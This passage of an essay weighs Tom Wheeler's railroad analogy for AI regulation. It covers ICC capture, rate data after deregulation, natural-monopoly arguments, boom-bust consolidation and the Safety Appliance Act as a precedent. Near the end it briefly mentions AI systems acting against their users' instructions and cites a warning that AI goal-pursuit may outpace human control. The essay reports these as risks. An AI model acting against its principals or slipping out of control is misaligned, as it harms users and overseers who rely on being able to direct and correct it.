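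In the second case, two railroads lowered their rate in 1965 for carrying steel from Pittsburgh to a factory in Kentucky, to match the combined price of shipping by barge and truck. The ICC rejected the new rate as too low. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1968 and praised the commission for avoiding a rate war.

Both cases fit the idea that the commission shielded carriers from competition. They fit less well with Boehm's view that the railroads controlled the agency, because the railroads wanted to cut prices and the commission was protecting barges. It is more accurate to say that the ICC had come to protect every carrier's share of the traffic.

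The railroads did badly under this system. Their share of freight between cities fell from about three-quarters in 1929 to under 40% in 1980, and in the 1970s the largest railroads earned only about 2.5% a year on their investment, according to *Railroad Regulation* (1990), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A successful cartel would have earned far more. GAO blames regulation for part of the decline, but also competition from trucks and barges that used publicly funded highways and waterways, the movement of factories and people to other regions, and inefficient labor practices.

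### What happened after 1980

The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 made competition the normal way of setting railroad rates. It let railroads sign confidential contracts with shippers and abandon unprofitable lines more quickly. Congress had already loosened the rules somewhat in 1976. The figures below are ICC figures from GAO's report and measure inflation-adjusted revenue per ton.

| Change in real rail rates | 1978–80 | 1980–87 |
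|---|---|---|
| All traffic | +9% | −22% |
| Farm products | +14% | −44% |
| Food products | +14% | −38% |
| Chemicals | +4% | −20% |
| Coal | +9% | −10% |
| Lumber and wood | −1% | +1% |
| Transportation equipment | +6% | +4% |

Two years is a short baseline, and economists disagree about whether deregulation caused the fall. *The Costs of Price Regulation*, an economics article, found that deregulation had not lowered rates and that regulation had cost only about $90 million a year, far less than earlier estimates. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The economist Wesley Wilson, whose 1994 study Christine Wilson cites, found that rates for most commodities rose at first and were lower only by 1988.

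The evidence is clearer for trucking, the industry with the weakest case for regulation. A 1989 Federal Trade Commission study found that rates were about 40% lower in deregulated markets than on comparable routes in Texas, where the state still regulated trucking.

Some railroad customers gained little from deregulation or were hurt by it. Rates for wheat fell less in the northern Plains, which had few railroads, than farther south. Big grain dealers negotiated discounts that small country elevators could not get. The dealers could then pay more for grain, so farmers took their grain to them. Rebates had drawn a similar complaint in the Gilded Age, but the discounts were now legal. Later the railroads regained some of their power over prices. GAO reported in 2007 that rates began rising in 2001 and rose nearly 9% in 2005, the largest annual increase in twenty years.

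Congress continued to protect captive customers after 1980. The ICC could still limit a rate where a railroad faced no effective competition, and the Surface Transportation Board took over that task when Congress abolished the ICC in 1995. The record therefore gives good reason to avoid minimum prices and barriers to entry, but much less reason to abandon the maximum rates of 1906, which Wheeler emphasizes. Still, the protection for captive customers was hard to use. GAO reviewed five pending rate complaints and found that they had lasted about seven years on average, longer than Troy's.

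The ICC can also be judged by standards other than price. The historian in The Conversation argues that the opponents of monopoly in the 1880s had political and moral aims more than economic ones. In 1886 a Senate committee said the great goal of railroad regulation was "to secure equality" between customers. By that standard, a rule that helped Midway at River City's expense could be a success even if average rates did not fall. Wilson's figures on consumer savings do not measure equality, although it is hard to see how keeping new truckers out would have increased it.

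### Would agile regulation prevent capture?

Wheeler can fairly reply that he has already rejected the rigid regulation that Wilson and Boehm attack. His codes of conduct, with their deadlines and regular revisions, would help in a case like the grain car, where customers waited four years for a better price. They would not have helped in the steel case, because the ICC meant to keep the price up and a faster process would have let it do so sooner.

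Letting an industry help write its own rules may make capture easier. For decades railroads set many of their rates together in "rate bureaus", with the ICC's approval and immunity from antitrust law. Under Wheeler's proposal, companies would also help draft codes for an agency to approve, although he adds outside experts and an agency that can act alone. Even so, each revision would give the companies another chance to influence the codes, and they can afford to send experts every time.

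Avoiding licensing, as Wheeler prefers, protects against regulatory capture better than acting quickly does. A commission that cannot control market entry or set minimum prices lacks the two powers that did most to turn the ICC into a protector of existing carriers.

Wheeler's co-author Asad Ramzanali has since joined Anna Lenhart in making a related case for a new agency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published on December 2, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that Washington keeps stretching old laws to cover new technology, much as programmers patch bad code instead of rewriting it. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules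 on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

The article also examines a popular alternative, an industry body for AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed this in the summer of 2026, and Wheeler cites FINRA as a model too. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even so, they add, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. Wheeler's plan meets Ramzanali and Lenhart's condition, because an agency would approve and enforce every code. But the rate bureaus met it too, so the plan would still depend on how well the agency supervises.

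### Nineteen years, and a wrong date

In the 2018 lecture, Wheeler says that Congress passed the railroad bill in 1905 and that the railroads then launched a propaganda campaign against regulation. He may have had in mind a rate bill that the House passed on February 9, 1905, by 326 votes to 17 (Voteview, *58th Congress > House > Vote 75*). Despite that nearly unanimous vote, the bill never became law. Representative William Hepburn introduced a new one on January 24, 1906, and it went to a Senate that had been hostile to similar reforms, according to the National Archives' *Hepburn Rate Bill*. The new bill became law in June. The railroads' campaign makes more sense with the correct dates, because they still had a law to stop.

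Wheeler gets the overall timing right in the Strand Consult article, where he counts 20 years from the founding of the Grange in 1867 to the creation of the ICC, and almost 20 more before Roosevelt helped give it real power. He concludes that Congress must move faster this time. If Congress passed an AI law in 2027 and again took 19 years to make it work, the law would gain its full force in 2046.

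Passing a law sooner would not by itself shorten the second wait. In *The Trans-Missouri Case*, Landry and Stone attribute the commission's early weakness to a series of Supreme Court decisions, the most damaging of which concerned a power that Congress had not spelled out. An AI law that required "fair" access to models without saying whether the agency could set the terms would be open to the same kind of lawsuit. This is a particular risk for agile regulation, which needs a law broad enough to cover products that do not exist yet.

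Spelling out more powers also has a drawback, because Congress was even slower to remove the ICC's powers than to grant them. Congress took 19 years to let the commission set maximum rates. After giving it power over minimum rates in 1920, Congress waited more than half a century before moving seriously back toward competition. Wheeler's agency would revise its codes as technology changed, but it would still need Congress to change its powers.

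## Is AI enough like a railroad for the lesson to carry over?

Even a commission that avoided capture would be the wrong remedy if AI companies lack the kind of power that railroads had. In his February 2026 article for Brookings, Wheeler wrote that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is relevant "not because AI is telecom" but because new technologies produce bottlenecks, which can give their owners lasting power. The railroad comparison depends on the same argument, so it works if AI has bottlenecks that competitors cannot get around and if the harms that matter most come from the terms their owners set.

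### One line or two

A railroad line can be a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can carry all the traffic at a lower cost than two. In an invented example, a line costs $1,000 to build and $1 more for every ton it carries. With 100 tons of traffic, a single company must charge $11 a ton to cover its costs. If a second company builds a line alongside and takes half the traffic, each must charge $21. Neither is likely to get that price, because once the track is built, carrying freight at any price above $1 a ton is better than not carrying it. Each company will undercut the other until one fails, or until they merge or form a pool.

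AI models have a similar cost structure. Creating a model requires a very expensive computation called training, while answering one more question costs little. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that AI may therefore be a natural monopoly, and that the government should consider regulating it much like a utility. Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) replies to them, not to Wheeler, but its argument bears on any comparison with railroads.

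Whether a fixed cost is high or low depends on the size of the market. If the town in the example shipped 10,000 tons, one line would need to charge 1.10 per ton and two would need to charge 1.20, and few customers would notice the difference. Goldstein and Salib think AI is closer to this case. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, against more than $13 billion in revenue for OpenAI in 2025. These figures are rough, and some are speculative. They also understate the industry's fixed costs, because a company that must keep training better models to hold its customers pays those costs repeatedly. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth.

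Their better argument is about the cost of catching up. They cite an estimate that improved methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every eight months, then imagine 19th-century track getting cheaper at the same rate. A line that cost 1,000 would cost 125 two years later, and a newcomer carrying 50 tons could break even at 3.50 per ton. The first company could still cut its price to 1 to drive the newcomer out, but it could not keep charging 11 without attracting a competitor.

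OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a better model, which it had trained for just over $5 million. Critics objected that the lower figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method.

Goldstein and Salib also challenge Wheeler's old idea that data is the coal and iron of the AI age, although they do not mention him. Companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires well-designed problems more than a large number of users, so a popular model is less likely to make an early lead permanent by using its users' data to improve and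 attract more users. Goldstein and Salib allow that user data could matter again if models have to learn jobs that nobody can simulate, such as an electrician's.

### Falling prices

Falling prices support their case. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens, or fragments of text, and that in August 2025 it released a more capable successor, GPT-5, at $1.25. Open models that would have led the field a few months earlier cost little or nothing. A company would probably struggle to keep overcharging for last year's abilities in such a market.

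Average prices reveal little about discrimination, though. Average railroad freight rates were also falling in the decades when farmers protested against them. The Midway farmer complained that River City paid less for a longer trip, which can be true even while every rate is falling. A price index also wouldn't show that Windsurf lost its access to Claude.

Cheap access to last year's abilities is also little help to a business that needs the newest model to keep up with its competitors. Goldstein and Salib recognize that a leading company can charge monopoly prices for whatever open models cannot yet do, but they expect each advantage to be brief. According to the study Wheeler cites, closed models still account for 96% of revenue. That share could reflect a real difference in quality, or lock-in that keeps customers from switching to cheaper models that would meet their needs.

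The disagreement is narrower for chips and cloud computing. Goldstein and Salib leave both out of their analysis, noting in passing that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. They therefore don't challenge Wheeler's figure that three companies have about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. At a panel in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists*, Wheeler said that "a handful of dominant players" had already closed and centralized the internet, and warned of the same pattern in AI. Even so, a startup unhappy with one large cloud provider can approach two others, whereas Midway had only one railroad and a wagon road.

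Even if AI did turn into a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that companies innovate most when they face real competition but can profit for a while from a lead. Goldstein and Salib most oppose utility regulation, in which the government accepts a single supplier and controls its price and quality. Wheeler does not propose that, and they are less hostile to measures that increase competition. His equal-access rule would help startups compete in applications, but it would also reduce what a model company can earn from being ahead.

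### What the crashes did to the railroads

Market structure can also change suddenly. American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, according to Fortune (2026). At the peak in the early 1870s, the country was spending $400 million a year on it, nearly 5% of its output. In such a boom, according to EconoFact, a site that explains economic research, companies race to build capacity before their rivals do, until it becomes clear that together they have built far more than anyone needs.

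The failure of Jay Cooke & Co., a bank that had financed much of the railroad construction, triggered the crash of 1873. The crash of 1893 began with a shortage of gold that made credit scarce, which was ruinous for companies as deeply in debt as the railroads. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm, says that roughly a quarter of all railroads went bankrupt in each crash.

A bankrupt railroad usually kept running. Its track was worth little for any other purpose, so a court appointed someone to manage the line while the creditors negotiated. Because the railroad temporarily didn't have to pay interest, it could charge less than its solvent neighbors and push them into bankruptcy too. To get it out of bankruptcy, somebody had to persuade the bondholders to accept less and then raise new money. J. P. Morgan was one of the few people who could do that on such a scale, and he used the opportunity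 to take control of the reorganized companies and combine lines that had competed.

By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage, Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Morgan's group built the Southern Railway from bankrupt lines. James J. Hill dominated the Northwest through the Great Northern and the Northern Pacific, the two railroads in the *Northern Securities* case.

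In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026), Wheeler warns that a railroad-style bust could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railroad history supports the warning but complicates the remedy. When the 1893 bust came, the ICC was already six years old and the Sherman Act nearly three. But the commission had no power over mergers, and the government did not win a Supreme Court case against a big railroad combination of the Morgan era until 1904. The Clayton Act leaves regulators better equipped today, but courts recognize a "failing firm" defense, which can excuse a merger if the target would otherwise go out of business. Merger law is therefore weakest in a bust, when Wheeler expects the dominant companies to buy their rivals.

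### Would an AI bust be similar?

West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first three months of the year, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026. The $700 billion is a little over 2% of American output, less than half the railroads' share at their peak, although the figure covers only four companies.

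Until recently, Fortune explains, investors were reassured that the biggest technology companies could pay for data centers out of their profits, whereas railroads had borrowed. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. The rest would most likely come from debt.

Still, companies with huge profits from advertising, software and retail are much less likely to go bankrupt than companies that sell only AI. This is a reason to take Wheeler's warning seriously. The buyers of bankrupt railroads after 1893 were mostly bankers, who had no freight of their own to favor, but the buyers after an AI bust might well be the cloud companies, which also sell applications.

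An AI crash would also leave behind less durable assets. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, whereas Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years. After a railroad crash, somebody could buy good track cheaply and run trains on it, but a newcomer who bought a bankrupt data center full of old chips would be competing against companies with new ones. This is a problem for the proposal in *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt paper published in March, that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. The buildings and their power connections would last, but the government would soon have to buy new chips, which are a large part of the cost.

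### Who keeps the gains?

Kshirsagar worries less about the crash than about what follows it. In his account, railroad investors lost money but society gained, because even a monopoly railroad could not capture most of the wealth it made possible. Farmers with access to distant markets specialized in the best crops for their land, bought machinery, and kept most of the benefit. He argues that railroads could not take more of it because they charged by weight and distance instead of taking a share of the crop, could not tell which farms were the most profitable, and lacked the skills and capital to run farms.

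He thinks none of the three limits applies to AI companies. No law requires their prices to be reasonable, they can see from usage which of their customers' products are succeeding, and they already sell software that competes with those products. He contrasts this with ordinary cloud computing, where Netflix rented servers from Amazon but ran its own code on them. A company that builds on someone else's AI model is, he says, "renting cognition", so the supplier provides much of what makes the product valuable.

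The claim about railroad prices is too generous to the railroads. The rates from Troy and Montgomery did not follow distance, and the ICC's own list of rates for Cincinnati set higher rates for higher classes of goods. Railroads charged what each kind of traffic would bear. AI companies publish a uniform price per unit of text, which is in some ways less discriminatory. The third limit was also weaker outside farming, as O.A. Dodge found in the lumber business. Kshirsagar himself says that railroads tried to expand into their customers' industries and that regulators stopped them.

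Kshirsagar's point about information holds up better. A railroad could count a farmer's carloads, but an AI company can potentially see what a startup's users want and how the startup provides it. Kshirsagar does not discuss Wheeler, but his argument supports Ramzanali and Wheeler's proposed ban on using a customer's data to copy its product. If he is right, such a rule matters more for AI than it did for railroads. He also thinks good open models would remove much of the AI company's advantage with less regulation, because anyone can run them without sending data back to a supplier.

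### Harm from the system itself

Everything so far concerns the terms on which companies sell AI, but an AI system can also cause harm by what it does, such as by helping someone break into a computer network or acting against its users' instructions. Wheeler once gave such harms little weight. In the 2019 Brookings paper, he compared warnings about AI to those of an Ohio school board that had called the steam railroad "a device of Satan". He judged the fear of thinking machines "overwrought" because researchers had largely stopped trying to imitate human thought and progress toward human-like AI was slower than people feared.

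That judgment looks much weaker now, because AI has advanced much faster than Wheeler expected and a system can do damage without thinking like a person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July 2026, fears about hacking had twice that summer led an administration that favored deregulation to improvise controls, first on models from Anthropic and then on models from OpenAI. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test the most advanced models before release.

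Wheeler's emphasis has changed as well. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Wheeler and Levin called for a supervised process to develop safety standards, continuing oversight of compliance, and a market that rewards companies for exceeding the standards. They also wanted companies to be able to work together on safety without forming anticompetitive alliances. In September 2026, Wheeler discussed AI's dangers directly in a Brookings podcast, *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*. His article that month, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, calls for making sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

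In October the White House and several leading companies announced a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it left the companies free to define their own oversight. This objection applies his Gilded Age argument to safety, and it does not depend on whether AI is a monopoly, because companies in a competitive market can also write rules that suit themselves.

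The railroad remedies are harder to transfer. An overcharged farmer knew what he had paid, could complain, and could in principle get the money back. If an AI-assisted attack damages a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no dealings with the AI company, and a refund would not repair the computers. Goldstein and Salib, who take the danger from advanced AI seriously, say that antimonopoly rules are the wrong tool for it.

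Access rules could even stop a model company from refusing a customer when it should, since a common carrier must serve everyone. Wheeler allows for this by making access subject to limits for safety and national security. Someone would then have to decide whether a company that cut off a competitor had a real safety concern or was using safety as a pretext. A loosely worded safety exception could nullify the rule, as the exception for competition did in the Troy case.

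Competition also creates a risk, because if other developers can match a leading model cheaply within a year, any dangerous ability it has will spread just as quickly, including to companies outside American jurisdiction. The ICC did not have to deal with foreign companies copying the railroads it regulated.

### Couplers and brakes

Railroad history contains a closer precedent for this kind of harm. Wheeler's 2019 paper mentions worker safety among the effects that the government regulated, but does not name a law. The main early federal law was the Safety Appliance Act of March 1893. At the time, brakemen often had to stand between two cars as they came together and guide the coupling by hand, and they stopped freight trains by climbing along the roofs to turn the brake wheels. Many lost fingers or hands, or were killed.

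Congress required railroads engaged in interstate commerce to use couplers that locked automatically on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. A worker hurt by unlawful equipment no longer lost his claim merely because he had known about the danger and kept working.

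The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 doesn't fit neatly with Wheeler's rule that government regulated the effects of railroads and left the technology alone, because couplers and brakes are technology. But Congress specified what a coupler had to do and left the design open, which is close to what Wheeler means by agile regulation. The Act's timing is a bigger problem for his 2026 claim that oversight of effects is impossible without open access first. Congress passed the Act 13 years before it gave the ICC power over rates, so it could require safe couplers without first settling what a fair rate was. Lawmakers could likewise require testing of AI models before deciding who may buy them and on what terms.

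This precedent also has limits. Railroads had until 1898 to comply, and the ICC then extended the deadline to 1900, a delay that would cover many generations of AI models. The remedy was also known in advance. Inventors had patented automatic couplers and air brakes decades earlier, some railroads already used them, and an inspector could check for them by looking at a car. Goldstein and Salib warn that AI systems' ability to pursue long-term goals may be growing faster than people's ability to control those systems. A law can require companies to test for this problem, but it cannot yet require them to install a device that fixes it.
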